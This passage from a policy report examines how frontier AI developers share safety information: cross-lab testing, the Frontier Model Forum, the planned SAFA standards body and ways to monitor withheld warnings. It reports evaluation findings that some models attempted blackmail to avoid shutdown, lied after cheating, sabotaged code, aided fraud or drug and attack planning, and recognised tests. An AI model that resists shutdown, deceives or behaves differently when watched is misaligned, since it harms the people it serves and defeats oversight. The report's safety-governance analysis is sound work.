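They also hold less detail than an engineer needs. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a typical entry, is a short AI-generated summary of break-ins that Anthropic had already announced. It attributes them to misconfigured test environments, but a developer checking its own systems would learn more from Anthropic's report.

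The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, such as what happened, who was harmed and how the AI system was involved. Seven of them are mandatory. If several governments adopted the framework, a developer could send the same account of an accident to each of them, and researchers could compare cases across countries. The Future Society (2026) reports that participants at its Athens meeting discussed how to build on the OECD's work to prevent and prepare for serious incidents.

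A common form doesn't ensure that companies fill it in or that their rivals see the completed forms. Because its criteria have to suit every kind of AI system, from hiring tools to self-driving cars, frontier developers would need to add more technical questions, such as what access the agent had, which safeguard failed and whether the model's written reasoning contained any warning signs. They could agree on those questions among themselves without a new law.

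## What do developers learn by testing each other's models?

Testing a rival's model can reveal a fault before it causes an incident. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their findings in late August.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that the companies gave each other special access to versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI (2025) specifies that both relaxed some of the safeguards that sit outside the models. The classifier Anthropic later added to Fable 5 would be one such safeguard. If filters like these had stayed on, the tests would have measured the filters as well as the models.

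The table gives the main results. Anthropic's come from an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

| Tester | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret when a user tries to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks: 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
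| OpenAI | Answering factual questions without web access | The Claude models declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| OpenAI | Behaving honestly in 13 scenarios that tempt an agent to cheat or lie | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall; Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse |
| Anthropic | Refusing to help with simulated crimes and attacks | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped much more readily than o3 or the Claude models |
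| Anthropic | Avoiding sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user | All models failed at times, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 most often endorsed users' delusions |
| Anthropic | Accepting shutdown when blackmail could prevent it | All models attempted blackmail in some simulations |

In one of OpenAI's 13 scenarios, an agent can get a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, although using it would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and checked whether the agent misbehaved and then whether it lied about having done so. Anthropic's methods included more open-ended conversations, in which an AI investigator examined each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each.

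The results for o4-mini show why a second tester is useful. The model resisted most of the disguised questions in OpenAI's jailbreak test, but in Anthropic's simulations it gave detailed help with synthesizing drugs and planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Those simulations could include instructions encouraging the model to be permissive. A developer that relied on the jailbreak test alone could have thought o4-mini much safer than it was.

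It is harder to say what the companies changed as a result. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found broadly matched its existing research priorities. It pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but Anthropic's tests probably contributed little to those improvements because OpenAI had launched the model in early August. OpenAI valued Anthropic's less familiar scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, and concluded that standard testing software would make future exchanges easier. Anthropic released its test materials so that others could use them without an agreement between companies.

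### Four depths of sharing

The 2025 exchange combined several kinds of sharing, which carry different risks for the company that gives something away.

| What a developer shares | What it can cost the giver | Have rivals done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Rivals can train their models to pass the test | Yes, including the materials Anthropic released in 2025 |
| Test results | Bad publicity, and a written record that regulators and plaintiffs can use | Yes, in the reports of August 2025 |
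| Access to a released model | The tester can look for weaknesses and copy the model's answers | Yes, with some safeguards relaxed, in 2025 |
| Access to an unreleased model | The same risks, plus early disclosure of the model's abilities and possible delay to its release | No publicly known case by early December 2026 |

A developer doesn't need a rival's cooperation to test a model that is already on sale. A study led by participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with researchers from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between competing principles. Anthropic reported that even models from the same company often responded very differently. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models from several developers that sabotaged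 code and assisted fraud while working as agents. Two of the paper's five authors work at Anthropic and one at the UK AI Security Institute. Studies like these are easier to arrange than an exchange between developers, but the companies whose models they test have no duty to relax safeguards or respond to the findings.

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal exchange in 2026, as The Information first reported in September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to a Chinese news brief, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the deal would have been legally binding and given each company access to the other's commercially available models, but not unreleased ones. Both would have promised not to keep the other's data. Like the contract between Ostrom's herders, the deal would have taken effect only if both sides accepted it. The companies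 abandoned it for unknown reasons, according to a second-hand account by Ehsan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

Ehsan, writing for investors, suggests several reasons why a company might withdraw from cross-testing. A rival that tests a company's model learns that model's weaknesses and could also use its answers for distillation. The risk of distillation seems manageable for small tests. OpenAI's jailbreak test used about 1,200 prompts per model and its honesty test used 1,300 runs, probably far too few to copy a frontier model. The companies could therefore agree to limit the size of tests.

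Liability is harder to avoid if a company releases a model after a rival has warned that it is dangerous, because the warning is evidence that the company knew. Elon Musk said that "the liability in that case would be enormous", according to Ehsan. That could make companies reluctant to invite tests, but it would also give a warned company a strong reason to act. Ehsan concludes that such testing almost certainly can't remain voluntary, but both companies published unflattering results from the voluntary 2025 exchange.

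Commercial disputes can still interfere with this testing. Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude shortly after the 2025 tests. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports an allegation that OpenAI's programmers had broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the dispute and the tests were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

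When developers test only released models, customers may already be using a dangerous model by the time a rival finds the fault. In July 2026, Musk proposed that leading developers review each other's models before release, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. He also suggested a more modest step, a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security.

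By September, OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the three companies had been in discussions for several weeks and compared the discussions to safety cooperation between airlines. He didn't say that the companies were testing each other's models, so his remarks are evidence of closer contact but not of another exchange like the one in 2025.

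### Why results are hard to combine

Shared results are most useful when developers can compare them, but companies usually build tests around their own models. In the 2025 exchange, OpenAI reused conversations in which human testers had got particular models to disobey their instructions. Suppose two models each fail 10 of 100 possible attacks, with no overlap between the two sets. A test built from the first model's failures would score that model at 0% and the other at 100%, although they are equally robust. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and warned against treating its results as a strict comparison.

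Test results also depend on the tools around a model. OpenAI's models accept a separate message from an app's developer that takes priority over the user's requests. In a test that asked models to tutor students without revealing answers, adding this message raised GPT-4.1's score to above 0.75 and o3's to above 0.98. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the message out of its main comparison. That made the conditions more alike but removed a protection that a real app could use. Most of Anthropic's tests used a text format that didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

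Automated graders can also make models appear to differ when they don't. OpenAI gave both Claude models a landlord's request for a lawful-sounding excuse to turn away families, old people and people with disabilities. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which instead recommended lawful criteria that apply to every applicant. After checking many such cases by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on the jailbreak test. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score its results, which could also have introduced bias.

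People can draw different conclusions from the same accurate score. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 factual questions and another answers 90, and each gets half of its answers right. The second model makes 45 errors to the first's 15, but it also gives three times as many correct answers. OpenAI found roughly this pattern between Claude and o3. A hospital might prefer the more cautious model, while someone who can easily check the answers might prefer the other. Developers that pool results therefore need to share the numbers of correct answers, errors and refusals, as well as any overall safety score.

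Tests also become less reliable as they circulate. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a test's 200 questions on its own, but its training data included the answers to 50 of them. It will get all 50 right and about 90 of the other 150, for a score of 70%. Test questions are therefore closer to a common-pool resource than most safety information is, because each company that receives them makes them more likely to end up in training data. Running a secret test on a rival's model can also expose the questions, since they pass through the rival's computers. The abandoned 2026 agreement included a promise not to keep the other company's data, which could have reduced this risk.

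Tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon are especially hard to share, because detailed questions and answers could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed common categories for these tests in *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* and a tiered approach to reporting them in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. A developer could, for example, publish which laboratory skills it tested and how human experts scored, but show the questions only to a government tester. Rivals would then know roughly what a score meant without receiving dangerous details.

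### Models that recognise tests

A shared evaluation is less informative if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. In 2025, both companies' models sometimes recognised that they were being tested. In OpenAI's tests, Opus 4 reasoned that a supervisor's demand for a promise might be "a test of decision-making under pressure", and o3 concluded that an impossible programming task was probably a trap.

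Models' suspicion that they are being tested has become a much bigger problem. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test for misaligned behaviour, in 96% of cases.

The figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because of its suspicion. But if suspicion does affect behaviour, it can badly distort comparisons. Suppose two models misbehave in 10% of cases when they don't suspect a test and never when they do. In tests, a model that suspects a test 96% of the time will misbehave in only 0.4% of cases, while one that suspects a test half the time will misbehave in 5%. The first model will look more than 12 times safer, although both would be equally dangerous in ordinary use.

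A rival's unpublished tests have the advantage that the developer can't have trained its model on them. Publishing the tests lets more companies use them but may help later models recognise the scenarios. Developers therefore have a reason to share results widely while keeping some test methods secret, even though secrecy makes the results harder to check.

### Testers who see several developers' models

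Government testers and independent evaluators can compare models without any developer having to open its model to a rival. They can use the same instructions, tools and graders for every model, which removes some of the differences that complicated the 2025 exchange. Shared testing also requires fewer agreements, because five developers would need ten to test each other's models in pairs but only five to work with one shared tester. OpenAI named CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute as bodies that could help to standardise testing.

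Developers give government testers access that they have not given rivals. The UK institute tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, whereas the proposed agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic excluded unreleased models. A government tester doesn't sell a competing model, so it has less to gain than a rival does from learning about an unreleased model.

Testers' agreements with developers determine what they can pass on. The UK institute, for example, published its own account of the Mythos 5 test that affected outsiders. A developer can also publish an outside review itself. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic released METR's independent review alongside the report, so readers could compare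 the two judgements.

A tester that finds the same fault in several models could describe the fault and how to test for it without naming the companies. This would be harder if only one model had the fault, because technical details might identify the model. A tester that passed one developer's confidential results to another could lose access to the first developer's models, and other developers might then refuse to work with it.

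Developers still decide how much most outsiders can see. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* made this point about a plan for outside experts to help investigate dangerous AI behaviour. Developers restrict access partly for commercial reasons and partly to prevent misuse, so Bucknall and Trager, in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, consider giving researchers only the access they need for a particular study. How much they need depends on the question. Someone testing jailbreaks may only need to send prompts and read the answers, but someone investigating whether a model recognises tests may also need to see its reasoning.

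An industry body could become another shared tester. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body with federal oversight that would test models before release (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned their own standards body, SAFA, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). If SAFA tests models, it will have to choose, as other testers do, between protecting a developer's secrets and warning that developer's rivals.

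## Who belongs to the industry bodies, and who makes their rules?

The Frontier Model Forum's private channel carries warnings only between members, and the Forum has published two different membership lists. In June 2026, its executive director named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). Two months later, the Forum's homepage showed four companies, omitting Amazon and Meta.

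The Frontier Model Forum's homepage probably lists only the founders. When Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the Forum described the other four companies as its "founding members", and its news list showed no departures up to September 2026. It is less likely that the Forum neglected to add Amazon and Meta, because the homepage promoted a report from April 2025, so someone had updated it since they joined.

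Amazon was still taking part in the Frontier Model Forum in November, when the Forum released its system for rating jailbreaks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* includes endorsements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Meta. Meta may still be a member, but the missing endorsement makes its membership in early December 2026 a little less certain than that of the other five.

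### How a developer gets in

The Forum has broadened its idea of a frontier developer. In 2023, Google's *Frontier Model Forum* defined frontier models as those more capable than the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, that would admit only a company whose model beat all others. The current definition, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, requires a general-purpose model to outperform all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. If the best model of a year ago scored 70 on a set of tests and today's best scores 90, a developer whose new model scores 75 qualifies.

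The Forum chose the broader definition so that more companies could contribute. The definition also keeps up with the technology, because the score a newcomer must beat rises every month. A rising score fits Ostrom's second principle, that rules should suit local conditions, better than a fixed one would.

Besides having a strong model, a company that wants to join the Frontier Model Forum must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier AI, publish guidelines for managing them, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, according to the Forum's *Membership*. It must also support outside research and help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that all members have published safety frameworks that identify advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But none of the published membership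 criteria directly tests whether a company can keep a secret, although leaks are one of the main risks of admitting it.

The members also control the Forum. Their fees fund it and their representatives make up its operating board, so they presumably decide whether to admit a competitor. In Valencia, a farmer who buys irrigated land gets the right to water with it, and neighbouring farmers can't turn him away for growing the same crops. A criterion such as a "proven commitment" to safety gives the Forum's members more discretion than those farmers have.

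### When an outsider has the warning

The companies outside the Forum include xAI, Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and most other developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose ten developers are equally likely to be the first to discover an attack that works on all their models. If six of them are members, outsiders will be first to discover four in ten of these attacks. An outsider can still warn a member, but they have no standing agreement about what the member may do with the information.

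Members also need to warn developers outside the group. If the six members repair their models and the other four developers don't, an attacker can switch to a model from one of those four. Open-weight models are harder to protect because developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, but a warning could still stop a developer from releasing another model with the same weakness.

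Chinese developers are the most difficult case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reportedly used the Forum to detect Chinese companies copying their models, and they could hardly do that with the suspected copiers in the group. Yet people outside China also use Chinese models, so the Forum's members benefit if those models are safe. A member could warn a Chinese developer about one dangerous jailbreak without giving it access to everything else.

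The best argument for a small group is secrecy. If each of six members has a 1% chance of leaking a warning, it stays secret 94% of the time. Adding six equally careful members lowers that only to 89%, but if each newcomer has a 5% chance of leaking, it falls to 69%. So the Forum could probably grow without losing much secrecy if it chose members partly for their ability to keep secrets. A larger group could also take longer to agree on anything, and members' lawyers and experts already spent a year on the 2025 sharing agreement.

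A broad group would receive more warnings and protect more models. The argument that cooperation may not work unless every leading developer takes part is weaker for sharing information than for slowing AI development. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, applied it to proposals for a slowdown, which she thought Meta would defeat by refusing to go along. A company that ignores a slowdown can overtake those that obey it, but one that stays out of an exchange mainly deprives the others of its own reports. The rest can still gain from sharing if their reports are valuable enough.

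### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In a July essay, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that the essay prompted talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on the idea. On 24 September The Information reported that they had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

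The companies first wanted the government to take part. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support inside the Trump administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the fullest account of the plan, points to public opposition from Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang. Both explanations could be true, since Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

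SAFA would have several jobs:

- supporting tests by outside experts before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning developers' existing voluntary promises into specific practices
- deciding who is qualified to audit models and developers

The incident rules matter most for information sharing because they could give developers a common reporting form, which they lack. It is unclear from the reported plans whether rivals would see the completed reports. The working group was also still debating whether SAFA should test models itself, which could duplicate work by CAISI, the government's testing office.

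Some of the people being considered to lead SAFA have close ties to the industry or its testers. The three companies reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He was a partner at the venture capital firm a16z and then a White House AI adviser until June 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Others considered for the top posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. 李 lists Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as possible science advisers. Barnes runs METR, which might want SAFA's approval as an auditor, and Christiano is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, but SAFA would need conflict-of-interest rules. The working group had not yet contacted everyone on its list.

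The companies had not settled who would belong to SAFA either. They expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of assessments, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models passed a capability threshold set by SAFA. The three companies could therefore decide when their competitors become subject to rules those competitors did not help write.

On 12 October, Meta launched models that it said could compete at the frontier (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). If the claim is right, a standard for frontier developers that left Meta out would be hard to justify. Including Meta without giving it a vote would conflict with Ostrom's third principle, collective choice.

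Meta doesn't reject every safety commitment. On 29 September it signed a White House accord along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord emphasises independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta and Nvidia may find a voluntary promise to the president easier to accept than a standards body run by three of Meta's rivals.

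The accord could also give SAFA more to do, because independent audits require qualified auditors. But the accord doesn't settle who belongs to SAFA, and the three companies had not publicly launched it by early December 2026.

### What FINRA has that SAFA lacks

FINRA regulates its own industry, but within a system that Congress created. Federal law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Under the plan for SAFA, no law would require companies to join and no agency would oversee it. The companies have not said how it would enforce its standards.

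| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Six developers, by admission | Undecided; three companies are organising it | About 3,000 firms, mostly because the law requires it |
| Who makes the rules | A board of members' representatives | Undecided | A board on which public members outnumber industry members |
| Government's role | None in running it | None | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals |

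FINRA's board also reserves seats for small, medium-sized and large firms, which elect their own representatives. This limits the power of the biggest firms to write rules that suit only themselves. SAFA could adopt a similar board without waiting for Congress, but it could not copy compulsory membership or government review on its own.

### The case for and against self-regulation

AI developers know their models better than anyone, can examine them before release, and have the money to pay for testing. Hassabis wrote that a testing body would need "substantial" funding, probably mostly from industry, to attract experts and pay for computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Some members of SAFA's working group doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests.

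Self-regulation can also begin before politicians agree. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the White House accord a largely positive step towards self-regulation, although he thought it left other questions unanswered. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favours less regulation. Self-regulation does have an advantage in speed, but it is easy to overstate. The Forum took 20 months after its launch to announce a sharing agreement among a handful of members.

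The main objection to SAFA is that companies will write rules for their own benefit. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of its regulator. Here the companies would have that control from the start. They could set standards that they already meet, or that are unusually hard for their competitors to meet.

Even a reasonable rule can have the second effect. If SAFA required developers to monitor users and cut off anyone planning an attack, a company that runs its model on its own servers could comply, but a developer of open-weight models could not, because it doesn't know who is using copies of its models. The rule might be justified, since a model without such controls may be more dangerous. But the companies writing it would also gain by excluding a cheaper competitor, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason had persuaded those companies.

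Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies deciding what they should be. He isn't impartial, because Cohere competes with those companies and could benefit from weaker rules. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it sells chips to AI developers and could lose business if safety rules slowed them down. Knowing the two companies' motives doesn't settle who should have a vote.

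Other critics have less obvious commercial motives. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new body, which may not solve the problem.

### The people outside the room

Ostrom's third principle is that the people who must follow the rules should have a say in them. At Alanya, the fishers who wrote the rota would also have suffered most if it had failed. The Forum's members also make their own rules, so it appears to satisfy the principle. But an AI industry body can satisfy it and still leave out the people with the most to lose. Patients at a hospital shut down by an AI-assisted attack, for example, have no seat on the Forum's board.

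In *Our purpose*, the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to help guide its strategy. Its current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the board of members' representatives. Outsiders can comment on the new jailbreak ratings until 21 December 2026, and the Forum says it will consult its members on the comments. A hospital's security team can therefore point out a mistake, but the member companies still decide whether to correct it.

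The Forum or SAFA could let public members vote on its rules while keeping its warnings within a smaller group. A hospital representative, for example, can help decide how quickly developers must share a warning without seeing a working jailbreak. Public members would slow some decisions, and they might come to depend on the companies for information. FINRA accepts similar drawbacks on its board, even though brokers' mistakes are much less likely to kill people than AI developers' mistakes are.

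### Equal duties for unequal developers

The Forum's published criteria are the same for all its members, which are large companies. Smaller developers could find the same duties much harder to meet. If a test before release costs $5 million, that is 0.025% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion, but 10% for one that brings in $50 million. But exempting the smaller developer could be dangerous if its model is just as capable.

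Spanish irrigators who receive the most water pay the most towards the canals. An AI body could similarly charge fees that rise with revenue, as FINRA does, and use some of the money to test small developers' models. The body would then decide whether a model needs testing based on its capabilities, and the company's size would affect only who pays.

The work of sharing warnings is harder to divide fairly. Suppose one developer has four times as many users as another and discovers 80 attacks a year, while the smaller company discovers 20. If both share everything, the larger company receives 20 warnings and the smaller one 80. Each warning protects four times as many users at the larger company, so the total benefit is the same for both, but the larger company writes 80% of the reports. It may come to feel that it is doing a competitor's work. That would be a serious weakness, because the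 successful cases in Cox and colleagues' review matched benefits to contributions far more often than the failures did.

Letting small developers withhold warnings would make this imbalance worse, and one of them might be the only company that knows about an attack. A better rule would require every developer to send a short warning within the same time limit, but expect a full technical analysis only from companies with the staff to write one. Large companies would still do more work, but they also have more users to protect.

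## Can anyone tell when a developer withholds information?

When a developer withholds a jailbreak it has found, its rivals receive no report, just as they would if it had found nothing. Taking water out of turn in Valencia was easier to detect, because a farmer had to open his gate and the farmer waiting for the water could see it.

Ostrom's monitoring principle covers both the resource and its users, which require very different checks for safety information. Monitoring the resource means checking that shared warnings are accurate and current, which recipients can do themselves. If developers share 100 jailbreaks, each can run all of them against its newest model and tell the others which still work. Monitoring the users means checking that each developer contributed what it had. Even if every shared jailbreak works, one developer could be withholding the most dangerous one, and a monitor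 would have to know what that developer knew to notice.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked how a developer could verify that its competitors follow best practices instead of cutting corners. They wanted companies to make *verifiable claims*, which are falsifiable statements that evidence can support or undermine. A company's claim that it has shared everything important is falsifiable in principle, but the company holds most of the evidence.

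### How likely does detection have to be?

In the five-developer game, each developer nets 1 a month if all five share, and a developer that withholds its report gains an extra 3 that month. The earlier version assumed that everyone notices a missing report immediately. Suppose instead that the others notice with probability p, and that sharing ends for good if they do.

A developer that withholds information gains 3 now but has a probability p of losing all future sharing. Future sharing is worth δ + δ² + … = δ/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor. The developer therefore has no incentive to withhold if p × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 3, which means p ≥ 3(1 − δ)/δ.

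| Discount factor (δ) | Value today of future sharing | Lowest chance of detection that sustains sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | No chance is high enough |

Impatience makes monitoring harder because a developer gains immediately from withholding information, while any punishment comes later. An impatient developer cares less about later losses, so deterring it requires a higher chance of punishment. The same is true of a developer that expects the group to break up soon, so monitoring that is good enough for patient companies may fail once they believe the race is nearly over.

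Slow detection also weakens deterrence. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, sharing honestly forever is worth 10. A developer that withholds for two months before the others find out gets 4 + 3.6 = 7.6, so it does better by sharing. If the others take three months, it gets 10.84 and does better by withholding, even though it is certain to be caught. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in, and its rivals could hardly have found it sooner.

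False accusations also do damage, and they can happen because a month in which a developer has nothing to report can look like a breach. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that a false accusation breaks up an honest group. That risk makes sharing worth less, and at a discount factor of 0.9 it raises the required chance of detection from 33% to about 73%. A monitor that treats every silence as suspicious could therefore do more harm than good.

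These thresholds depend on the game's invented payoffs and on the doubtful assumption that the other developers would stop sharing. They are still useful for comparing monitors because they show that a monitor can help without catching every breach.

### What outsiders can see

| Monitor | What it can see inside a company | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers | Nothing directly, but they may meet the same attack | Accidents, and flaws in only one company's model |
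| Users and victims | Nothing directly, but they see what a model does to them | Near misses, and often which company was responsible |
| Independent evaluators | The model, and any records the company provides | Whether the company already knew about a flaw |
| External auditors | Controls, logs and staff, within an agreed scope | Anything outside that scope or missing from the logs |
| Employees | Whatever their jobs give them access to | Problems that other teams know about |

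Rival developers come closest to Ostrom's farmers, because they have a direct interest in receiving the missing warning. Suppose one developer hides an attack, and each of the other four has an independent 10% chance of encountering it. The chance that at least one does is about 34%, which just passes the threshold for a discount factor of 0.9. But encountering the attack doesn't prove that the silent developer knew about it. That developer can say it never noticed, and this may well be true.

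A developer that fixes a flaw without telling the others can leave evidence that it withheld information. An evaluator could run the same 500 jailbreaks against every developer's model each week. If a jailbreak stops working on only one company's model and the other developers receive no warning, the evaluator has a reason to ask why. The company may have fixed the flaw by accident while retraining its model, so the change alone doesn't justify a penalty.

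Evaluators could also test sharing directly. Suppose outside researchers privately report 20 serious jailbreaks to a developer, all covered by its agreement with the other developers. The staff of the sharing body then count how many reach the other members. If eight arrive, the developer has withheld 12. This would provide a count instead of a guess, but only for flaws that outsiders find.

Victims have the strongest reason to complain, but they may not know there is anything to complain about. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion itself and learned from OpenAI whose models were responsible, but the Philadelphia police did not know about their false tip until Anthropic told them. Victims can sometimes obtain a company's records by suing, and Duball mentions a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. However, a lawsuit has to start from a known incident, so it is a poor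 way to find hidden ones.

Developers largely determine how much independent evaluators see. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach to letting outsiders evaluate its models would produce meaningful oversight. An outsider's request for records can reveal more than tests of a model. Anthropic, for example, had missed its January break-in until it collected records for METR.

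The public knows less about the government's evaluations. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, and that only selected companies would know the details. Secrecy can stop developers from training models to pass the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out whether the government asks developers about incidents.

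Most of these monitors depend on people outside the company using the model. An unreleased model has no customers to notice odd behaviour, and rivals can't buy access to test it. Outsiders may hear of a problem only if the model reaches someone else's system, as OpenAI's models did in July, or if somebody inside the company discloses it. Yet a rival training a similar model could need the lessons from the company's internal tests more than a report of another jailbreak for a model already on sale.

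### The auditors due by 31 December

External auditors could see some of what happens before release. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 calls for an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's internal controls work. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), those controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.

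The accord gave no dates, but after a meeting with the White House task force on 3 December, the companies committed to hiring an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The commitment is voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their controls, so an auditor who starts on time may have no standards to check against for the first month.

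The White House has also described the auditors' job more loosely than the accord does. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it said their purpose is "to monitor model safety". That could mean continuous checks on the models or an occasional review of the company's procedures, and the two would reveal very different things.

Each company is to hire its own auditor, which presumably means choosing and paying it. An auditor that hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could review controls it helped design, or accept a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they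 start and to submit their own work to independent review.

Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so stricter qualifications could bring it business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also written by someone in the audit industry, argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have an obvious interest, but the problem they describe is real, because a company has little reason to pay for a strict audit if a lenient one also satisfies the accord.

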